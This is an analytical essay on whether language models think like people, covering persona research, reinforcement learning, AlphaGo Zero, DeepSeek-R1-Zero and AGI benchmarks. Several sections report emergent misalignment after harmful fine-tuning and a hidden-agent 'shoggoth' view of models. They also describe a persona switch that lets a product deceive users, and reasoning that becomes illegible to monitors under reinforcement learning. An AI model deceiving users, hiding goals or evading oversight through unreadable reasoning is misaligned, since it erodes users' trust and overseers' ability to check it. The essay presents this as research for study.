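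Studies of models' internal activity give the account more support. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training made the model misaligned. Strengthening the feature made bad behaviour more common, and suppressing it made bad behaviour rarer. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another study found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how far a model is acting as an assistant. That direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make such reuse look more common than it is.

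In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four open-weight models back to web documents, which were often about villains and domination. Human stories may be a source of the villainous persona, but post-training on more text with those themes was not sufficient to cause emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of a model's own writing, also plays an important part.

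Harmful training may do more than select a different character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 characters. Before the harmful training, 19% of GPT-4o's ratings were at either end of the scale. Training on insecure code raised this to 73%, and the same amount of training on secure code raised it to 48%. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question again as the same character. Their general knowledge showed no detectable decline. Costa and Vicente suggest that the training damaged the network's ability to simulate distinct characters. A model that had only switched to a villain should still be able to play other characters properly.

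### Mistakes that no person would make

Marks and colleagues discuss several behaviours that seem to be evidence against their account. Models have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests, although such strings would not persuade any ordinary character.

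Their explanation is that the network is simulating a human-like Assistant badly. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know better. A string of gibberish that breaks a model's restraint is like a drink that affects the author and, as a result, the character.

This is plausible for each case, but it makes the account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as support and strange behaviour counts as a fault in the simulation. A fairer test would measure the network's abilities separately. If a network could count the letters in "strawberry" when continuing other kinds of text but failed as the Assistant, limited ability couldn't explain the failure.

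The defence also narrows the persona account. On this view, the Assistant has human-like intentions, and the network carries them out with whatever abilities it has. An assistant could have a thoroughly human character and still add 36 and 59 by a method that schools don't teach. The persona account is a better guide to how an assistant will treat a rude customer than to how it will do arithmetic.

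### A hidden agent or a neutral simulator

Marks and colleagues contrast two extreme pictures of what produces the Assistant, if the Assistant is a character. In one, the network is a *shoggoth*, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. It has its own goals, which may be quite alien, and wears the Assistant as a mask. In the other, the network is more like an operating system running a simulation. The Assistant may pursue goals, but the network has none, just as the laws of physics have no purposes for the people who live under them. The actress whom Yudkowsky and Soares describe is closer to the shoggoth, because she has a mind separate from her roles.

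If the network is a neutral simulator, anyone who understands the Assistant's character well enough could predict what the product would do in a new situation. If it is a shoggoth, that prediction could fail, because the network might behave very differently once playing the Assistant was no longer useful to it.

One test of a trained network is to see what it writes when it isn't playing the Assistant. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. A base model behaves this way, and the result shows no sign of an agent behind the Assistant. Another test gave less clear results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only to continue a message from a user who was about to toss a coin to decide Claude's task. Heads meant working out a probability with dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's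 water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

So post-training had changed the network's predictions even for words that weren't the Assistant's. This could mean that the network itself has preferences, which would fit the shoggoth picture, or that the Assistant's traits have carried over into other text, which would fit the operating system picture. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter.

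They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers then train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so no character is being dishonest, but the product still deceives the user, which someone who studied only the characters would miss.

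### Will the persona survive heavier training?

A network can learn chess or Go from rewards alone, without copying human games, so skill and purposeful play don't require a human-like persona. Marks and colleagues expect post-training to rely on personas while it remains modest in scale and rewards responses a helpful person might give. They accept that much more post-training could teach new forms of goal-directed behaviour. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression, for which they offer no measurement, is that the persona account didn't become less useful.

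*How does reinforcement learning affect models*, a LessWrong post, argues that the persona selection account fails once reinforcement learning becomes strong enough. Weak rewards may look like persona selection because they favour careful or helpful answers that some human character would have given anyway, but strong rewards favour whatever behaviour earns them. The post's main evidence is that the chain of thought can become harder for people to read under strong rewards, which we wouldn't expect if training only chose between human-like characters. This is a real difficulty, but only if the chain of thought is something the Assistant says. If it is just working space for the network, it could become unreadable while the Assistant's character stayed the same. Marks and colleagues are unsure which it is.

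*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) compared publicly available models with different kinds of post-training as they played assigned characters. Accuracy varied least between characters in models trained with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. These models also seemed to express the assigned character less faithfully. This fits the idea that such training favours one standard way of solving problems, whichever character the model plays. However, the models came from different companies and differed in other ways, so the rewards may not be the cause.

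Reinforcement learning might also distort a persona gradually instead of replacing it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post expected an assistant's idea of honesty, for example, to change until it no longer interfered with completing tasks. One reply compared this to how a bat's wing and a whale's flipper evolved from the same ancestral limb, though neither looks much like it. An assistant could likewise start as a human character and eventually resemble no character in its training text.

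The blog post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account for current models but argues that it offers little reassurance about superintelligent ones. Human text contains no real examples of a kind superintelligence, so a network trained to become one would have to extrapolate. The post's author sees no reason why rewarding a model for maths and programming would change it in the way that a person's own reflection changes them. One reader replied that people have no such example to follow either, so the problem isn't specific to language models. Another expected the motives that training had already strengthened to persist as the model became more capable. Nobody has tested these predictions, but if the post is right, human text would have less influence on a model's character as the amount of other training increased.

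### Errors that any limited reasoner might make

Some resemblances between people and models may not come from human text. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they choose between gambles, and Yechiam and Tarabeih cite work in which models did so too. Copying from human text would explain this, but so would imprecise estimates. If the true chance is 1%, an estimate can be too low by at most one percentage point but too high by many. Noisy estimates of small chances will therefore tend to be too high on average, even in a system that never learned from human text.

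*CogBias* (2026) attributes models' biases to statistical patterns in their training data, but human biases to evolution and limited resources. Models also have limited resources, such as a fixed number of layers. The paper's experiments measure and reduce models' biases without varying the training data, so they can't show where the biases come from.

The closest thing to a test comes from Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*. They trained a small transformer on a million sums and on no ordinary text. The sums were of the kind that a rational person would need when choosing between gambles. The expected value of a gamble is

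EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

where each x is an amount of money and each p is the probability of receiving it. A 50% chance of $100 is therefore worth $50. Other sums discounted money that would arrive later.

The researchers then gave the network gambles from earlier experiments, written as sums, and fitted the vectors it produced to people's choices. The table shows how much of the variation in those choices the fit explained in the largest set of gambles.

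| What the network learned from | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Sums with realistic probabilities and amounts | 70.8% |
| Sums with all probabilities and amounts equally common | 69.3% |
| Realistic sums, each answer with a 50% chance of the wrong sign | 61.4% |
| Nothing | 21.0% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that human-like choices could arise from learning to calculate expected values, without any human language. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it. The network never chose between gambles. The human pattern may have come from fitting its vectors to people's choices, which explained a fifth of the variation even when the network was untrained. Learning arithmetic clearly made the vectors more useful for predicting those choices, but a vector can contain the information needed to predict a biased choice without the network having the bias. The "realistic" sums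 also drew on human data, since their probabilities were based on English phrases about chance and their amounts on payments from British bank accounts. But making the sums realistic added little.

Earlier experiments suggest that some human-like biases in models come from limited ability and others from human text. GPT-3's errors on the Cognitive Reflection Test largely disappeared in ChatGPT and GPT-4, as we would expect if they came from limited ability, although new training data could also have removed them. Human-like preferences between gambles lasted longer. There is no particular reason to expect greater ability to remove a preference that isn't a mistake, so inheritance from human text is the more natural explanation for these. Transformers also have different limits from people. A transformer keeps direct access to the start of a long problem, which a person forgets. If a model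 shares a bias that forgetting causes in people, the bias probably didn't come from a limit of the model's own.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train networks on records of simulated people choosing between gambles. The simulated people would weigh small probabilities correctly in one set of records, too heavily in a second, and too lightly in a third. The researchers would train identical small and large networks on each set, then give them all the same brief post-training to pick gambles for themselves, using only gambles without small probabilities. They would then test the networks' own choices on new gambles with small probabilities, without fitting anything to human data.

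If networks inherit the bias from the records they learn from, their bias should vary with the bias in those records, and networks that learned from accurate choosers should show none. If the bias comes from limited reasoning, even those networks should give small probabilities too much weight, though larger networks should do so less. Both effects could appear together, and the experiment would then show the size of each. Because a bias is an error mainly in one direction, mistakes equally common in both directions would support neither explanation.

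## Training that goes beyond human examples

Training a system without human examples is one way to test how much its resemblance to people depends on them. In the best-known experiment of this kind, AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go in 2017 without seeing a human game. It used a convolutional network, not a transformer, but later work on language models follows the same idea.

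### One network, two teachers

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. The versions of AlphaGo before AlphaGo Zero first learned to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs and then improved by playing against themselves (Quanta Magazine, 2017). One of these versions beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero skipped the imitation and learned only by playing against itself.

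*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. Its network takes a board position as input and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. The network began with random weights. Before each move, a search program used it to explore 1,600 possible continuations, which usually produced a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the search's moves and the actual winner of the game. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. Training lasted three days and 4.9 million games.

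For the moves, the loss was

loss = −Σ π(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the network's probability for move a and π(a) is the probability the search gave it. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. There, π(a) was 1 for the move the person played and 0 for every other move, which reduces the formula to −log p, the loss that language models use in pretraining. The main difference between the two networks was therefore whether the moves they learned from came from people or from their own search.

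The network trained on human games predicted human moves better. Its first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-trained network. But the self-trained network played better. When the two played each other, both using search, it was winning within its first 24 hours of training.

A network that had never seen a person play still agreed with professionals in 49% of positions, even though early in a game there are more than 300 legal moves. That agreement can only come from the game, because good players of any kind will find many of the same good moves. A larger network that trained itself for 40 days agreed slightly more often, in 51.3% of positions. So getting stronger didn't steadily reduce agreement with human play, although the two networks differed in size as well as training.

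AlphaGo Zero likewise resembled human players in some ways but not others. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, much as human beginners do. It later discovered corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it was slow to learn ladders, which are chases across the board that people learn among their first lessons. It also depended heavily on search. Without it, the larger version's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. People also imagine continuations, but they can't examine 1,600 of them in less than half a second, as AlphaGo Zero's search could.

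The larger version also beat AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games, by 89 games to 11. This suggests that starting from human games didn't help in the long run and may have hurt. But Master also used board features that people had designed by hand, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

### Why Go is a favourable case

AlphaGo Zero was given no strategy, but it did have perfect knowledge of the rules. Its search needed the rules to work out the position after each simulated move, and the rules also determined the winner. Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole position.

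Few human tasks are like Go. A doctor can't try 1,600 treatments on a patient and keep the best. The result may take years to appear, and people may disagree about whether it was good. No rulebook could tell a program how a widow will respond to a letter of condolence. For tasks like these, human examples supply information that a program can get from the rules and the score in Go.

Another advantage of Go is that every finished game has a winner, so even two players who place stones at random produce a result to learn from. A transformer with random weights would respond to a mathematics problem with gibberish. Practically every attempt would be equally wrong, so rewarding correct answers would teach it almost nothing.

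### Rewards without worked solutions

The Chinese company DeepSeek got round this problem by starting from a base model when it built the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how they trained it by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. A program checked each response and rewarded it for a correct final answer and for following a simple format, with the reasoning before the answer. The model saw no human-written solutions in this phase, and the reward did not depend on how it reasoned. The researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what it could discover.

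For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and training compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question, so the method can only strengthen something the model already does at least occasionally.

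On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. The base model's training text ran to July 2024, so it may have included discussions of that contest. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after that date, so memorization can't explain most of its success.

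People still contributed a great deal. The mathematics problems came from exams and competitions, and people had worked out the answers. More importantly, the base model had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say it had therefore seen a lot of written reasoning, which let it produce plausible attempts for the rewards to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all, R1-Zero did without human solutions in only one phase of its training.

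The model's reasoning still reads like human reasoning in many places. As training went on, its responses got longer and it checked its work more often. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common as at the start. An intermediate version wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Training had not rewarded it for sounding surprised. People use such phrases when they recheck a calculation, so the base model already associated them with checking, and rewarding successful checking would have made both more common.

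In other places the text was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through its reasoning. Bilingual people also mix languages when they talk, so this is less inhuman than it sounds. DeepSeek trained a smaller model with and without an extra reward for staying in one language. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. The reward kept the mixing under control and left the model about as good at mathematics, but slightly worse at programming.

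DeepSeek deliberately made its released model, DeepSeek-R1, sound more like a person. Staff rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more using their versions as examples. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues warn that this style reflects their own design choices and doesn't show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. A chain of thought that sounds human is therefore poor evidence that the model's process matches a person's, at least when developers have trained it to sound that way.

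### Models that set their own problems

R1-Zero needed people to write the questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model both sets problems and solves them, and a code interpreter checks the answers. Suppose the model writes a program that doubles a number and adds 1. The problem can then be to find the output for the input 5, which is 11, to find the input that gives 11, or to work out the program from several inputs and their outputs. Training rewards the model for solving problems and for setting ones that are difficult but not impossible.

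This removes human questions as well as human solutions, but the method still starts from a pretrained model. For example, *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies it to two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model pretrained on code and text, and examines whether self-play produces reasoning the base model wasn't capable of.

The same question matters for R1-Zero. If rewards only make a model more likely to use methods it already had, it will mostly use methods it learned from human text. If rewards can produce new methods, some may be unlike anything people wrote. Researchers have reported both results, and the difference may depend on how unfamiliar the task is and how long training lasts.

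### When the reasoning stops sounding like language

If models are developing methods of their own, their written reasoning might show it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found lines in GPT-5's reasoning that make no sense to a human reader, including "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". Users also see milder cases, such as "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. That example comes from a website that translates the dialect of Anthropic's models into plain English. Sullivan and Koller (2026) quote both sources in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* and ask when such language appears.

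They define *language drift* by comparing the probabilities that people and a model give to each possible text t, made up of some reasoning and an answer:

drift = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) ÷ π(t))

Here P(t) is the human probability and π(t) is the model's, and the result is averaged over prompts. The first part of their argument is easy to accept. Training on examples pulls everything the model writes towards a fixed set of texts, so it can't increase drift without limit. Rewards for correct answers depend only on the answer, so any reasoning that reaches the same answer earns the same reward, however strange. Reinforcement learning therefore allows unlimited drift but doesn't necessarily cause any.

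Sullivan and Koller also prove that loosening any limit on drift would allow a higher reward. They conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance. This doesn't follow, because their measure counts any difference from the way people write, including a difference in how often the answer is wrong. Suppose that 90% of people answer 47 × 6 with 282 and 10% with 242, and that a model writes the same plain English as they do. If the model answers 242 only 1% of the time, its drift is 0.14. If it does so one time in a million, its drift is 1.06. The drift keeps growing as the mistake gets rarer, even though the model's reasoning stays just as easy to read.

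The two researchers expect this objection. They argue that if a model reasoned like people but gave the right answer to problems people usually get wrong, the same words would have to mean something different in its reasoning. But some people solve some hard problems and explain their solutions clearly, and a model could learn to write like them every time. Its reasoning would then be very different from the average person's but no harder to follow.

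Their experiment is more informative about readability. They trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, either with rewards for correct answers or on worked solutions. They then showed other language models the first tenth of a model's reasoning, the first two tenths and so on, without the question, and had them guess its final answer. A negative number in the last column of the table means that the models trained with rewards had reasoning that was harder to follow.

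| Base model | Correct before training | After rewards | After worked solutions | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

The reward-trained Llama and Gemma models were still harder to follow than example-trained versions that were about equally accurate. In one case, Llama referred to the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. Qwen hardly drifted. Sullivan and Koller think this is because it could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to discover something new. That is plausible, but three models can't establish it, since Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting accuracy. The test also gives low scores to reasoning that leaves the decisive figure until the end, however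 clearly it is written, so it isn't purely a measure of readable English.

Copies of Llama trained separately with rewards were also worse at following each other's output than copies trained on worked solutions, and the same was true of Gemma. Each reward-trained copy seems to have picked up its own odd habits. This counts against the idea that rewards lead models towards one efficient machine language, because copies that shared a language should follow each other's output well.

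Drift can be much smaller than the GPT-5 passages suggest. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that the legibility score of the language model Qwen3-14B fell by 2.1 points when it was trained only on rewards for correct answers. Another language model graded legibility, and the paper's own training method scored 94.1 on the same scale.

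Such figures are hard to compare. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), some studies test whether a person could follow the reasoning, some look for meaningless text, and others test whether a weaker model can use the reasoning to catch bad answers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence about legibility but define the term differently. The paper proposes a common score from 0 to 4, assigned by a language model whose grades researchers have checked against human grades.

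Even a reliable legibility score wouldn't measure whether a model reasons the way people do, since a person's private notes can be unreadable to everyone else and still record ordinary human reasoning. In 2025 a researcher named Jose found that models did considerably worse when he removed the illegible parts of their reasoning, so those parts were useful. They might be a kind of shorthand, or they might help only because each extra token gives a transformer another pass through its layers, in which case the words themselves would hardly matter.

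### Brackets before words

Reinforcement learning takes human examples out of the later stages of training. Other researchers have tried replacing some of the text at the beginning of training with *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules and have no meaning. In one kind, every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket, so ( [ ] ) is allowed and ( [ ] is not. To predict the next bracket, a model has to keep track of which ones are still open. English requires something similar when a verb has to agree with a subject several words back.

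*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) reports experiments in which transformers learned to predict strings of this general kind before they saw any ordinary text. The researchers call this stage pre-pretraining. They measure its value by how many extra steps on ordinary text a model without it would need to catch up. If 500 steps on brackets saved 1,000 steps on text, for instance, each bracket step would have replaced two steps of text.

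Training on the best formal languages helped more than training on the same amount of additional ordinary text. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed about a third fewer tokens to reach the same loss as one trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of text alone, and it did better on tests of grammar. Attention heads that formed while the model learned the formal language remained important for those tests. So a model can learn some of what it usually learns from human writing, such as how to connect items that are far apart, from strings that no person wrote to communicate anything.

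The saving may not hold for other languages or larger models. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tried the same idea with smaller models in several languages, including Czech and Albanian, and two ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with the same model, formal language and human language, some runs needed less text and others needed more. The billion-weight model was also trained on only a tiny fraction of the text that commercial models learn from. A model trained on trillions of tokens has plenty of opportunity to learn about distant connections from the text itself.

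Training on brackets also can't teach a model about Nairobi, why someone would be angry, or what a rice cooker is. And researchers chose these formal languages because the languages share some of the structure of human grammar, so the choice itself brings in some human knowledge.

### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems are running out of things to learn from human data in fields such as mathematics and programming. They expect future systems to learn mainly by acting and observing the consequences. For example, a fitness assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice.

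They also object to teaching machines to reason as people do. They point out that a system that had learned from human thinking thousands of years ago might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits, and one that had learned from it three centuries ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To do better than the people of its time, either system would have had to make predictions, test them and notice when they were wrong. They doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect systems that learn from experience to find better ones.

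Sutton made a stronger objection in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later that year. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say but not what will happen, and that because it has no goal in the world, nothing that happens there can correct it. This describes pretraining fairly well, because the model has to predict the text even when the text is wrong. The objection applies less well to R1-Zero, since a program checked its answers and training corrected it when they were wrong, though most of the consequences that matter to people are harder to check than a math answer.

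The usual reply is that learning by trial and error needs a starting point. Animals have one at birth, and Karpathy thinks that pretraining on human text gives language models roughly what evolution gave the newborn zebra. R1-Zero supports this reply, because its rewards could only strengthen attempts that its base model could already make. Silver and Sutton's own example of the new approach, DeepMind's theorem-proving program AlphaProof, also began with proofs written by people before it generated many more of its own.

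Sutton accepts that human knowledge could in principle be a useful start, but he thinks that in practice researchers who begin with it tend to become attached to it, and that methods that learn from experience eventually overtake theirs. AlphaGo Zero's victory over Master fits that history, but in Go a program can start from random moves and still find out who won. For tasks without such a score, nobody has yet shown what would replace human text. What a zebra inherits prepares it to live as a zebra, whereas text gives a model the words, methods and perhaps some of the biases of the people who wrote it. How long these last will depend on whether later training rewards them, penalises them or does neither.

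## Does general capability need human-like cognition?

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it the beginning of the AGI era. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Researchers have proposed many tests over the decades but have never agreed on one.

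Whether a capable machine has to think like a person depends partly on how we define general intelligence. Some definitions consider only what a system accomplishes. Others require human mental abilities, so any system that meets them will resemble people in some ways.

### Three things "general" can mean

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Meeting this definition requires succeeding at tasks across many jobs, which a system could do by thoroughly inhuman methods. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object to equating intelligence with economic value. They cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered setting the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profit, and reply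 that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

Their own definition is an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They take the range from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities drawn from more than a century of psychological research on which test scores rise and fall together. They score ten abilities, each worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
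|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in two abilities and zero in another. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the score for each ability, because a system could score 90 overall and still be badly impaired if it couldn't store anything new.

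François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC benchmarks, has argued since 2019 that a system's intelligence is how efficiently it learns new skills, regardless of the skills it already has. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn anything a person can, as efficiently as a person does.

A learner can meet one of the three definitions and fail another. A bright ten-year-old picks up new games quickly, but she can't do calculus and has never had a job. A program that did every company's accounts would be worth a lot of money but might be unable to learn draughts. Astra learns new games in fewer moves than most people, but it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-step workflows. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, so the news site EconoTimes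 (2026) treats it as an open question whether the model meets the charter's definition.

The definition based on human abilities also partly settles the question in advance. If general intelligence means having the human set of abilities, then a generally intelligent machine needs them, and no experiment could show otherwise. The definition's speed tests, for example, include reacting to a signal and drawing circles with a mouse, so a machine that could prove theorems but reacted slowly would lose points. But the tests measure what a system can do, so it could pass them without using human processes.

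*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that taking the list from psychology helps because nobody can quietly shorten it after seeing which tests a system fails. But it notes that covering ten abilities is not the same as transferring them to unfamiliar conditions, which Chollet's definition emphasises.

### The record to autumn 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of the problems across the whole benchmark and published a corrected version, with 43 problems in Tier 4. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on that version. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The correction may have raised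 the score a little, since a correct answer would be marked wrong if the answer key had an error, but it can't account for most of the rise.

The other striking rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's own paper, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must discover what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures so that general knowledge wouldn't help. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

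A player who finishes a level by trying everything has not learned it efficiently, so the score depends on the number of moves:

score for a level = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

The score can't exceed 100%. If the human needed 10 moves and the AI needed 20, the AI gets 25%; if it needed 100, it gets 1%. The human move count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that people have completed every game, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the logs of the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

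At the launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and an April revision of the foundation's paper put Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9%, with the same weights, under conditions that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory.

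### One model, two scores

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task. It shows the model each new grid, passes on its move and determines how much of what happened earlier the model can still see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too.

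GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out much of the game again on every turn. A child doing long multiplication would have a similar problem if someone rubbed out her working after each digit and left only her notes in the margin. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

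ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison for Astra on non-public games. Developers can set how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with OpenAI's memory features and no extra reasoning than on the standard harness with maximum reasoning. Keeping what it had already worked out evidently helped more than thinking harder each time. Without those features, it did worse with low reasoning effort than with none, possibly because a model that doesn't reason in private puts more into the notes it keeps.

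The gap means that some of the low scores of the spring and early summer reflected forgetting that the test imposed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on these puzzles even though, by OpenAI's account, it had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Part of that apparent unevenness came from the harness. A comparison of its 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% spread widely, but the figures come from different tests. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's earlier coverage had repeated the mismatched comparison.

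Other scaffolding can supply the solution itself. With a harness that people had written by hand, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game those people knew and 0% on one they didn't, so the strategy had come from them. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet makes a similar distinction, ruling out software made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use. A setting that preserves a model's reasoning contains no information about how to win, so the 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do with a working memory. ARC Prize still reports the standard score, both to compare companies fairly and because it thinks a future AGI should manage by choosing for itself what to note down.

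Neither score shows that a model could learn any task whatever. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize explicitly declines to call Astra AGI. Developers may also have trained models on similar puzzles. Gemini 3 once used the standard ARC colour code in its reasoning without being given it, which suggests that earlier ARC tasks were common in its training data. Opus 5 gives a further reason for doubt, because Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. We would expect this if some of its skill was specific to familiar kinds of game, though it doesn't show what Anthropic trained it on.

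### Reliability

The organisation METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) reports that this horizon has grown exponentially. It was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. METR's tasks are not demanding enough to measure later models well, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

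If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, 12 hours shrinks to 70 minutes, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). (The article presents these as figures for GPT-6, but the 12 hours matches METR's value for Opus 4.6, and METR does not appear to have published a horizon for Astra.)

The size of that drop is informative. Suppose a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its chance of success would halve with every 12 hours, and the 80% horizon would be

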